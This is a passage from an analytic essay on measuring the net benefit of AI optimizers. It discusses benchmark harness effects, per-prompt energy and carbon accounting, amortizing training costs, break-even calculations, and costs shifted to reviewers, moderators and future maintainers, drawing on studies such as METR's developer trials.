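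*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports newer results on nine tasks. Self-tuning entries were allowed 1.5 times the base budget, which is 13.3 hours instead of 8.9 on the language-modelling task. The rules still don't count the work that comes before an entry. A team could spend a year finding default settings that suit every task without adding to its entry's measured time. A firm that downloads the finished algorithm can reasonably leave that year out, but a firm that paid for the work should count it.

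Hardware can change which algorithm is faster. Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than MARS, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in their benchmark. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other team used much smaller batches, probably because it had fewer chips. A firm choosing an algorithm should therefore trust the comparison whose hardware is most like its own.

### Which parts count as the optimizer

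A language model often has a less clear boundary than the components discussed so far, because it works inside a harness, the software that passes it information and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

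ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a fuller breakdown for the previous model. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
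| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |

Unlike minutes, these contributions don't add up, because the gain from each component depends on the other. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the standard harness and less than one under the adapted harness. Switching from the standard harness to the adapted one added 81 points at low effort and 36 at maximum, and each figure is correct for its effort level.

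ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes the comparison like for like. ARC Prize also thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI argued against this harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature, so a test without it measures a setup that few customers would run.

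OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument resembles the finding about Lion and AdamW that identical settings can favour one competitor. Using different harnesses risks unequal effort, if one company polishes its harness and another is tested with whatever was available. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled. The 100% is more relevant for choosing a model to use with OpenAI's own tools, and the 70.3% for comparing different companies' models when all get the same minimal help.

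The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. OpenAI had already given the same two features to an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. The near-perfect score required both the newer model and the harness.

The buyer's baseline also matters. A firm might run GPT-5.6 Sol in software that discards its reasoning, then switch to a newer model and turn on the memory features on the same day. It can credit the whole improvement to the two upgrades together, but it shouldn't credit all of it to the new model, because changing two settings would have nearly tripled the old model's score on these games.

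## Count what the optimizer consumes and spread its one-off costs

The net gain for the whole system is the measured gain minus what the optimizer itself consumed. Some of that consumption recurs with every use, such as the electricity for each request to a language model. The rest happened before the first use, when developers trained the model and the buyer set it up. An assessor can meter the recurring consumption, at least in principle, but spreading the one-off consumption across uses requires a forecast of how often people will use the optimizer.

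### What one prompt uses

Many optimizers run on language models that firms rent over the internet, and the companies operating those models rarely publish what a request consumes. Google published figures in August 2025. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, or 0.10 Wh under a narrower system boundary. The table shows the components in Wh per prompt.

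| Component | Most efficient 10% of data centres | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Building overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 |

In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, the company's summary for general readers, Vahdat and Dean (2025) attribute the 0.10 Wh to counting only the active chips, but it also reflects a favourable sample, which Elsworth and colleagues chose to imitate a benchmark test on busy machines. Across the fleet, the chips alone use 0.14 Wh. Adding the other components raises that fleet figure by a factor of 1.7, and the choice of sample explains the remaining factor of 1.4.

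The calculation starts from metered power. For each machine:

- total energy = average power × hours assigned to the model × PUE
- overhead = average power × hours assigned × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle hours
- active energy = total − overhead − idle energy

Elsworth and colleagues split the active energy between the AI chips and the host in proportion to the power each draws, add up the energy for all the machines and divide by the number of prompts. Suppose a machine averages 10 kW over 24 hours, including 4 idle hours at 3 kW, in a building with a PUE of 1.1. It accounts for 264 kWh, of which 24 are overhead, 12 idle and 228 active. If it answered 1.1 million prompts that day, each used 0.24 Wh.

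The same calculation works for a firm that runs an optimizer on its own computer, where idling can account for most of the energy used. The bus depot's scheduler uses 2 kWh a night. A small computer drawing 83 watts around the clock uses that much in a day, whether it plans the charging once or a hundred times.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median prompt is one model's average, not a measurement of a single prompt. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models behind the assistant by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt in that ranking, and report that model's average. They avoided the mean because a few heavy prompts would distort it. The figure therefore describes an ordinary prompt fairly well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts is a bad way to estimate total energy. Suppose a small model answers 60% of prompts at 0.2 Wh each and a large one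 answers the rest at 1.2 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh but the mean is 0.6 Wh, so the total is three times what you would get by multiplying by the median. If the small model's share then falls to 45%, the median rises sixfold while total energy rises by only a quarter.

Google also reported that the median energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. Because they don't publish the full distribution, readers can't tell how much of the factor of 23 came from a switch to a model that uses less energy for the median prompt. Using less energy per prompt also doesn't mean that total energy use fell, since people may send more prompts.

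### What Google left out

Elsworth and colleagues count only what Google can control, so they exclude outside networks and users' phones and laptops. They judge the networks inside the data centres to be negligible for text prompts, and leave training and data storage to future work. Operational control is a sensible boundary for engineers deciding what to improve next. It is less suitable for judging whether an optimizer helped, because the resources used by other people's equipment still count.

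Google calculated carbon emissions with the market-based method, which credits the company for the clean power it buys. In 2024 this gave 94 grams of CO2 per kWh, against 345 grams with the location-based method. At 94 grams per kWh, using 0.24 Wh causes 0.023 grams of emissions. Hardware manufacturing and other sources add 0.010 grams, so the published total is 0.03 grams. With the location-based method, the total would be about 0.09 grams. The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that the market-based method lowers the reported number without showing the emissions where the power was used. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts the method for a worldwide fleet but wants both figures.

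The water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers only water that evaporates on site. Power stations also use water, and Mytton notes that this is usually the larger part. Elsworth and colleagues call their result orders of magnitude smaller than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* reports a reply from Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote the study that gave the 50-millilitre figure. Ren said Google had compared its on-site water use with his study's highest total. Elsworth and colleagues give that study's range as 10 to 50 millilitres, so Ren has a point about both the choice of number and the boundary.

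Mytton also objects that Google never defines a "prompt" precisely and doesn't report energy use per token (a word or piece of a word) or for the heaviest prompts. Its figures also leave out images, video and the AI answers in its search engine. According to Vahdat and Dean, no independent party has verified the results.

Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* criticizes coverage that calls Google's figures misleading without showing how large the corrected ones would be. For carbon, the correction raises the figure from 0.03 grams per prompt to 0.09. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot one question can ignore either amount. But if an optimizer saves 0.05 grams for each prompt it sends, whether it helped depends on the carbon accounting method, because the saving is larger than the first figure and smaller than the second.

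### Two measurements of the same model

Published measurements of energy per prompt differ widely, even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compare two for Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. One implies about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other about 0.28 Wh, a sixfold difference.

The two measurements used different boundaries and assumptions, and batching is probably an important difference. When a chip answers many requests together, they share much of the work of moving the model's parameters through memory, so each request uses less energy. The AI Energy Score benchmark sends requests one at a time to keep comparisons simple, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark imitates the batches of a commercial service. An assessor should choose the test that resembles how the optimizer actually runs. If it sends requests to a busy rented service, the batched figure is closer. If it has a leased machine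 to itself and sends one request an hour, even the higher figure may be too low, because the machine idles between requests.

Estimates of AI's energy use also depend on the software that produces them. *Life Cycle Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Plociennik, Watjanatepin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they can differ by a factor of four between tools. Some tools assume a chip runs at full load whenever they lack data, which overstates its energy use.

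Converting energy to carbon can widen the spread again. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* (September 2026 version) estimates the energy use of closed models by matching them to open models that its testers could measure. By default, it assumes on-site gas power at 640 grams of CO2 per kWh and a PUE of 1.45, which gives 928 grams for every kWh reaching the machines. Google's carbon factor and its PUE of 1.09 give 102 grams, so estimated emissions for the same work on identical computers would differ ninefold.

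Companies have published little to narrow these ranges. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 Wh, but didn't explain what that figure covered. In July 2026 Google was still citing its comparison of May 2024 with May 2025.

### Why a prompt is a poor unit for an agent

Since that comparison, more work has moved to AI agents, which plan a task, run programs, read the results and try again. One typed prompt can set off dozens of requests. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tallied eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that they used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range from 60 to 290. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would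 have used 0.3 kWh.

About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the agent reread at each step. Rereading a token uses less energy than reading a new one, but Anthropic doesn't publish how much less. Hausfather assumed it uses 10% as much, because that is the ratio of the prices, and also tried 1% and 25%. He is a heavy user, and he cites another estimate of only 41 Wh for a whole median session, compared with about 600 Wh for his own. A firm should therefore count the tokens in its own logs before using someone else's average. It should also check how the logs record tokens, because Claude Code repeats each response's totals on several lines, and adding up every line would have overstated Hausfather's tokens by a factor of 2.2.

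An optimizer's running cost includes its failed attempts. Plociennik and colleagues point out that people often prompt a system several times because the first answer isn't good enough, and include the extra prompts in the cost of the task. If a route planner needs three attempts to produce a plan that drivers can follow, the running cost of that plan is three requests.

### What development adds

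Before releasing a model, developers test designs, prepare data, abandon failed runs and train the final version. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a July 2026 paper by Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues from Amazon and its cloud business, compared projects that disclosed this work. The final training run caused 37% of the project's emissions for BLOOM, a large open language model, about 50% for OLMo, a family of open models, and 4% for Moshi. Moshi was a new kind of speech model built from scratch at a new laboratory, so most of the computing went into finding out what worked.

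International standards for life-cycle assessment let assessors leave out a process only if it is too small to matter, typically below 1% of energy or mass. Experiments that use 50% to 96% of a project's energy exceed that limit. Yet *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 studies of AI's environmental effects, finds that published work still concentrates on training and use, with far less on creating datasets, adapting finished models or disposing of hardware.

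BLOOM's developers disclosed enough to show what each extension of the boundary adds.

| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|
| Power the chips used for computing in the final run | 24.7 |
| The above, plus idle machines and shared infrastructure | 39.3 |
| The above, plus hardware manufacture | 50.5 |
| The whole development project | 123.8 |

All four totals describe one model, so a developer could lower its reported emissions fivefold just by choosing the first row.

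Bashir and colleagues sort these choices into four dimensions: activity (which development work counts), power (which electricity counts within that work), life cycle (whether to include making the hardware), and geography (how much carbon each kWh represents). Geography can outweigh the other three. BLOOM's final run used French electricity at 57 grams of CO2 per kWh and emitted 25 tonnes. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model of similar size, used electricity at 429 grams per kWh and emitted 502 tonnes. Emissions differed 20-fold, and the grid accounted for a factor of 7.5. Bashir and colleagues therefore want developers to report energy separately from emissions.

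They also propose three reporting tiers, according to what stands in the way of a fuller account.

| Dimension | Tier 1: possible now | Tier 2: needs more data | Tier 3: needs agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Final training run | Experiments and data processing | How to divide a base model's training among the firms that build on it |
| Power | Whole system during the final run, including idle time and overhead | Whole system during all development | How to divide the power of a shared cluster |
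| Life cycle | Hardware manufacture, from public estimates | Hardware manufacture, from suppliers' own data | Common rules for calculating it |
| Geography | Yearly average for the local grid | Hourly data | Average or marginal, location-based or market-based |

The tiers give developers less reason to report nothing, because a company that doesn't know how to divide its shared research can still publish the energy used by its final run. But Tier 1 alone would have captured only a small part of Moshi's emissions, so a Tier 1 report needs at least a rough estimate of what it omits, which Bashir and colleagues also require.

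### Development costs in money

Announced training costs need the same scrutiny. As the previous section noted, pretraining made up over 95% of DeepSeek V3's training cost. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than 25% of the computing budget for research and development at each of three companies: OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The percentages are compatible because the 95% is a share of the cost of training one finished model, while the 25% is a share of what a company spends on computing for all its research and development.

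Suppose a company announces that training its new model cost $5 million. If final runs account for a quarter of its research computing, the company spent $20 million on research computing, not counting salaries. Charging all $20 million to the new model would probably overstate its cost, because some of the experiments will also help with later models. A rival that already knew the training recipe could repeat the final run for roughly $5 million, but one that had to discover the recipe would spend far more.

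For a buyer, the price of an optimizer may already include part of its development cost. The depot pays $15 a night for its scheduler. If the vendor uses some of that to recover its training costs, an assessor who adds a share of those costs to the fee counts them twice. The fee doesn't account for training emissions, so adding a share of those to the depot's carbon total doesn't count them twice.

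The fee can also be too low to cover the full cost. Epoch AI calculates from press reports of company projections that Anthropic expected about $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models, on $4.5 billion of revenue. Investors were paying for much of what customers used. A firm asking whether an optimizer saved it money can use the price it paid, but a government asking whether society gained has to include the investors' share.

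### Spread the cost over a lifetime of use

Amortization divides a one-off cost among the uses it makes possible:

charge per use = one-off cost / number of uses over the model's life

If a hypothetical model's final training run emitted 1,000 tonnes of CO2, each request's share is 1 gram over a billion requests, or 0.1 gram over ten billion. If development as a whole emitted 25 times as much as the final run, as it did for Moshi, those shares become 25 grams and 2.5 grams. The result can therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 grams, a 250-fold range, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

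Dividing by the number of requests also gives a one-word classification the same share as a long conversation. Bashir and colleagues cite a sixfold difference in energy between requests to a single model, and a more than 25-fold difference between types of task. They suggest dividing by tokens for text models, and by seconds of chip time for comparisons across text, images and sound. Chip time gives the fairest split, but it is harder to forecast because it depends on how demanding the requests are as well as how many arrive.

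Even the number of requests is hard to predict. A model's owner retires it when something better appears, not when it wears out, and the timing often depends on competitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo lasted about 16 months and GPT-4 about 25. Demand can also change suddenly, as when traffic to ChatGPT rose 55% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. If such a rise lasted for a model's whole life, it would cut each request's share of the one-off costs by about a third. When anyone can download a model, nobody sees its total use, even afterwards.

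Bashir and colleagues recommend starting with a cautious forecast, updating it at least once a year and making a final correction when the model is retired. Suppose the developer in the example forecasts ten billion requests and assigns 0.1 gram to each, but retires the model after four billion. It has accounted for only 400 of the 1,000 tonnes. The developer should raise the final figure to 0.25 gram per request and correct its earlier reports. Without that correction, any developer that forecast too many requests would leave some of its emissions unreported.

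Whether an assessor can safely ignore training depends on how many requests the model serves. Bashir and colleagues calculate training's share of the emissions per request for a large model that took about 45,000 MWh to train. At 10 million requests a day, the share is 94% even on their narrow boundary. At 10 billion a day, it is 2% on the narrow boundary and 8% on the wide one. Google's exclusion of training could therefore be a small omission for a heavily used model but a very large one for a model that few people use. Some estimates do include training. Ostrovsky puts a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message at about 0.6 Wh, counting a share of development. Subtracting Google's 0.24 Wh from that would not give the energy used for training, because development is broader than training and the two figures cover different models and prompts.

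### Who should count a shared model

Many firms adapt an existing model instead of training their own, a process called fine-tuning. Suppose a developer emits 1,000 tonnes training a base model, and 50 firms each emit another 10 tonnes fine-tuning it into an optimizer. The total is 1,500 tonnes. The firms' reports will add up to 50,500 tonnes if each firm includes all the emissions from base training, and to 500 if none includes any of them.

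The usual allocation methods don't solve this, because dividing by physical use requires data that nobody has for downloadable models, and dividing by revenue requires figures that firms won't disclose. Bashir and colleagues suggest three conventions: only the original developer reports the training, the developer publishes an amount to count for each download or request, or each user reports a fraction and explains it. The first avoids double counting in a national total, but it understates what every fine-tuned optimizer consumed. A published amount per request would be more useful to a buyer comparing optimizers, provided the developer corrects it as use grows.

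Updates make it unclear where the boundary falls in time. If a developer retrains its model every month, an accountant can treat each version as a new product or add the retraining to the original model's total. Plociennik and colleagues ask how much of an earlier version's burden should be assigned to a later one, and no standard specifies the share.

A depot deciding whether to send a finished model one more request should count none of the emissions from training that model. Those emissions count in full when a developer is deciding whether to train it. The depot's business may also encourage the developer to train a new model, but an amortized share of the old model's emissions doesn't measure that effect.

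### How many uses it takes to break even

Let *F* be the one-off cost, *s* the saving per use before the optimizer's own costs, and *r* the running cost per use, including fees, energy and staff time spent checking the results. After *n* uses the net gain is

*n*(*s* − *r*) − *F*

which is above zero only when

*n* > *F* / (*s* − *r*).

All the quantities must be in the same unit and use the same baseline. If the optimizer's consumption per use, *r*, is at least as large as its saving per use, *s*, it never breaks even. If *r* is only slightly smaller than *s*, a small error in either one greatly changes the number of uses needed to break even. For example, an optimizer that took 1,000 kWh to build, saves 1 Wh per use and consumes 0.9 Wh per use needs 10 million uses to break even. If it actually consumes 0.95 Wh per use, it needs 20 million.

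Suppose a programmer uses 20 prompts to have an agent rewrite a program, and the new version saves 0.5 Wh each time it runs. The agent uses energy only once, because running the new program needs no further AI. At Hausfather's figure of 150 Wh per prompt, the rewrite uses 3 kWh and breaks even after 6,000 runs. An assessor who instead used Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a chat prompt would expect it to break even after about 10 runs.

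A program that runs every minute reaches 6,000 runs in about four days, while one that runs once a month would take 500 years. Hausfather's full range, 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, puts the break-even point between 2,400 and 11,600 runs, so the first program still breaks even within days and the second still takes centuries. A more precise energy figure would matter only for a program that people expect to run several thousand times before replacing it.

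The break-even point also depends on the baseline. Suppose the bus scheduler cost $1,800 to install. Compared with plugging the buses in on return, it saves $549 a night after its fee and pays for itself in four nights. Compared with a simple timer, it saves $9 a night and takes 200 nights. A depot that plans to replace its chargers in six months should buy the timer, because the scheduler wouldn't pay for itself by then.

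An assessor can also calculate how overstated a claimed saving could be before the optimizer's own emissions exceeded the real one. Google predicts where aircraft will leave contrails, the heat-trapping clouds behind planes, so that pilots can avoid those areas. Google's *AI for sustainability* estimates that this avoided warming equivalent to about 3,000 tonnes of CO2 in 2025. The computing emitted 380 tonnes, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, a newsletter article on Google's 2026 environmental report. The estimate could therefore be almost eight times too high and the real saving would still offset the computing emissions. Google modelled the contrails on the altered routes and on the cheapest ones to produce the estimate, which nobody has independently verified. If the computing emits 380 tonnes every year, the net saving is 2,620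 tonnes a year, which would offset even a hypothetical 10,000 tonnes of development emissions in less than four years.

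## Look for costs moved to other people or to later dates

The break-even calculation requires a running cost for each use, and a firm can get most of that figure from invoices, meters and timesheets. But an optimizer can also make work for people who don't record it, or for the same people a year later. An assessor will usually find that work only by searching for it.

### List the people and ask what each does more of

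For the task the optimizer performs, an evaluator can list who supplies the inputs, who receives the output, who checks it and who competes for the same resource. The list should include the users, because they may not record the time they spend on the tool. The evaluator can then ask what each person has done more of since the optimizer arrived, and what they will probably be doing more of in a year. People can usually name a new chore before they can estimate the time or money it takes, so it helps to ask about activities first and estimates afterwards.

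For the bus depot's charging scheduler, a first list might look like this.

| Person | Link to the task | More of now | More of in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable clerk | Supplies inputs | Entering route changes before the evening | Updating entries for new routes and buses |
| Drivers | Receive the charged buses | Checking the charge before leaving | Stopping for top-ups, if the new charging pattern wears out batteries |
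| Night supervisor | Checks the plan | Finding out why a bus is still empty at midnight | Struggling to set times by hand when the scheduler fails |
| Workshop next door | Shares the power line | Running machines earlier to avoid the 10 pm peak | Paying for a bigger connection |

These are guesses for the depot to check, and any that prove right need a dollar figure. Small chores matter most when the optimizer only narrowly beats its baseline. The scheduler saves $9 a night compared with a timer. If the clerk spends ten extra minutes a night on route changes, at $30 an hour, that costs $5 and leaves $4. If the supervisor also spends 20 minutes chasing empty buses at the same wage, that costs another $10, and the depot ends up $6 a night worse off than with the timer. Even with both chores, the scheduler would still save $534 a night compared with plugging in on return.

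An optimizer can help overall even if it gives someone more work. If it saves a programmer an hour but takes half an hour of a reviewer's time, it has moved some work to the reviewer, but the two together are still half an hour ahead. This becomes a net loss if the reviewer's time is worth more than twice the programmer's. If the reviewer was getting busier anyway, the optimizer may not have caused the extra work. Much of the best evidence on such cases comes from programming, because software projects keep a dated record of who wrote and checked each piece of code.

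### The user's own time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and models from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 series. The developers recorded the time they spent on each task, including any corrections that a reviewer asked for.

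The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Recorded times | +19% |

To see where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking the output. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so a vendor who counted only accepted suggestions would have missed the time spent reading and rejecting the rest.

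These developers lost time overall by using AI on these tasks. Becker and colleagues found little sign that the developers had also shifted work to reviewers. Code quality was similar in both conditions, and the developers spent about as long on corrections, although the trial didn't time the reviewers. The trial also didn't put a value on ease. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept slower work if it was less tiring.

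The developers recorded their hours and still wrongly believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. They did each task only once, so nobody could compare how long it took with AI and without it. They forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, and misjudged only the difference that AI made. Counting output wouldn't have corrected them, since they wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they were allowed to use AI.

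The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now well out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks and the new developers took 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero, and METR regards the figures as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

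Some developers also ran several agents at once and worked on a different task in the meantime, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. This is an allocation problem like those with shared computers in the last section, except that the shared resource is a person's attention. An assessor can avoid it by comparing what the developer finishes in weeks with and without the tool, instead of timing each task.

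More recent evidence suggests much larger gains, but the measures are less direct. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than an experienced developer could in 24 unaided hours. Three AI models estimated the unaided hours from the finished changes. The estimates don't include the time other people spent reviewing the code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

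People's own estimates have risen too. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed in mind. An assessor today shouldn't assume that AI slows programmers down, but should still time them rather than ask them how fast they work.

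### Colleagues who check the output

In an open-source project, outsiders submit proposed changes called pull requests. A few core maintainers read each one, ask for corrections and decide whether to merge it. If AI makes pull requests easier to write but no easier to review, outsiders save time while maintainers have to spend more time reviewing.

GitHub released Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, as a limited preview in June 2021, with official support for five programming languages. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), Xu, Medappa and colleagues looked for shifted costs in 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company. They compared projects written mainly in the five supported languages with projects in others, such as C and Java, for a year before and a year after the release.

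Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison would predict. They also had 2.4% more rework (further changes after the first submission) with the number of pull requests held constant. The quarter of contributors who had been least active beforehand made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests.

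That pattern fits a transfer of work from newcomers to maintainers, but its size is doubtful. Xu and colleagues estimate that a core contributor at Microsoft would review about 10 more pull requests a year and make 164 fewer commits. Ten more reviews couldn't take as much time as 164 commits unless each review also became far longer, so something else probably explains most of the drop. The increase in reviewing was also only weakly significant when they analysed all contributors together. They couldn't see who used Copilot, so they inferred it from the programming language.

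The study doesn't show a net loss either. Its title treats a maintainer's own commits as productivity, but a maintainer who writes less and reviews more may be doing what the project needs most. The projects as a whole received more code, and nobody measured how useful that code was or how many hours the reviews took.

A firm can look for the same pattern in its own version history, which records who reviewed what and when. A growing review queue is the warning sign. Suppose a senior engineer can review 30 changes a week, and a team of juniors used to produce 28 but produces 36 with a coding assistant. The queue grows by 6 changes a week, and after ten weeks a new change waits two weeks for review. Each junior's timesheet still shows time saved, but the firm releases only two more changes a week than before, because the senior engineer's time now limits releases. A one-week trial would have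 shown a queue of only six changes.

### Strangers who sort through submissions

Unlike a reviewer inside a firm, people outside it often can't complain to the person who made the extra work. Xu and colleagues mention cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, which used to pay rewards to people who reported security flaws. The project ended the scheme in January 2026 because AI-generated reports were taking up reviewers' attention without revealing anything they could act on. Because of other people's reports, a researcher who finds a real flaw in cURL now gets no reward for reporting it.

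The same thing has happened on a larger scale at arXiv, the server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 each person may submit at most two new papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators stepped in only when somebody went far above it.

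| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

AI didn't cause all of this growth. Submissions rose by about 9.6% a year between 2016 and 2024, and at that pace there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026. The other 15,600 or so are a rough upper estimate of what AI added that month, if nothing else changed the trend. If each took a moderator ten minutes, a figure assumed for illustration, reviewing them would take 2,600 hours a month, or about 16 full-time jobs. September's submissions also created work for paid staff, leading to almost 9,000 support tickets.

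Other authors lose time as well. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait for days or weeks (quoted in Gault 2026, 404 Media). Authors with delayed papers never see the weak ones, but they lose time because they need the same moderators. The search list should therefore include people competing for the same resource as well as people who handle the output.

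The cap moves some of the burden back to people who submit papers, including some who didn't cause the problem. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited the flow of published science to fit its volunteers' spare time. Avasthi argues that someone who uses AI and automated laboratory equipment may get from a question to a result in days, and would now have to hold some results back. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The cap may be easy to avoid, too. The science blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its co-authors, so large groups can take turns submitting.

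Submissions set another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily average rose only from about 1,345 to 1,360. One month's total also doesn't show how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

There is a strong case that work has shifted to other people, because somebody has to check every paper and arXiv can count the papers. It is harder to say whether science as a whole has lost. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets arXiv's standards, and some of the extra papers must be worth having. A university that judges its researchers by the number of papers they post will see only a gain, even if science as a whole has lost.

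### Code that becomes harder to change

Sometimes the person who saves time now is the one who loses time later. Programmers call it technical debt when a shortcut that saves time now makes later changes slower. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for technical debt in 806 GitHub projects that started using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by a configuration file that Cursor users can save alongside their code. They compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had been growing in much the same way but never adopted Cursor.

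In the first month after adoption, projects made 55% more commits and added roughly three to five times as many lines of code. In the second month, commits were up by only 14.5%, and from the third month the gain in speed was no longer statistically detectable. The changes in quality lasted, based on the averages for all the months after adoption.

| Measure | Change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
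| Commits | +2.6% (could be chance) |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% |
| Warnings from a program that checks code for problems | +30.3% |
| Code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow | +41.6% |

A team that ran a one-month trial would have reported a very large gain in speed. After six months, it would have been working at about the same speed as before, with more code to maintain.

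He and colleagues found that projects slow down as code complexity and warnings build up, but that this can't fully explain why Cursor's effect on speed faded. They estimate that complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out the gain. Many developers probably just stopped using Cursor. The gain persisted in months when people were still editing its configuration file. An assessor who sees a gain fade should therefore find out whether people are still using the tool before blaming the quality of its output.

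Part of the rise in complexity comes from program size, because a bigger program has a higher total score whoever writes it. After adjusting for size and pace of development, He and colleagues estimated the extra complexity at about 9%. So most of the later burden came from having more code to maintain, and a smaller part came from code that was harder to follow than what people would have written.

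I read this as reasonable evidence of a cost moved to a later date. The matched comparison makes it stronger than a simple correlation, although teams chose when to adopt Cursor and may have changed other things at the same time. The study can't show a net loss, because nobody measured the value of what the extra code does. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not carry over to a company with mandatory reviews. Complexity scores, as He and colleagues point out, were also designed for code that people write. If an agent makes the next change, the same complexity may be less of a problem than it would be for a person.

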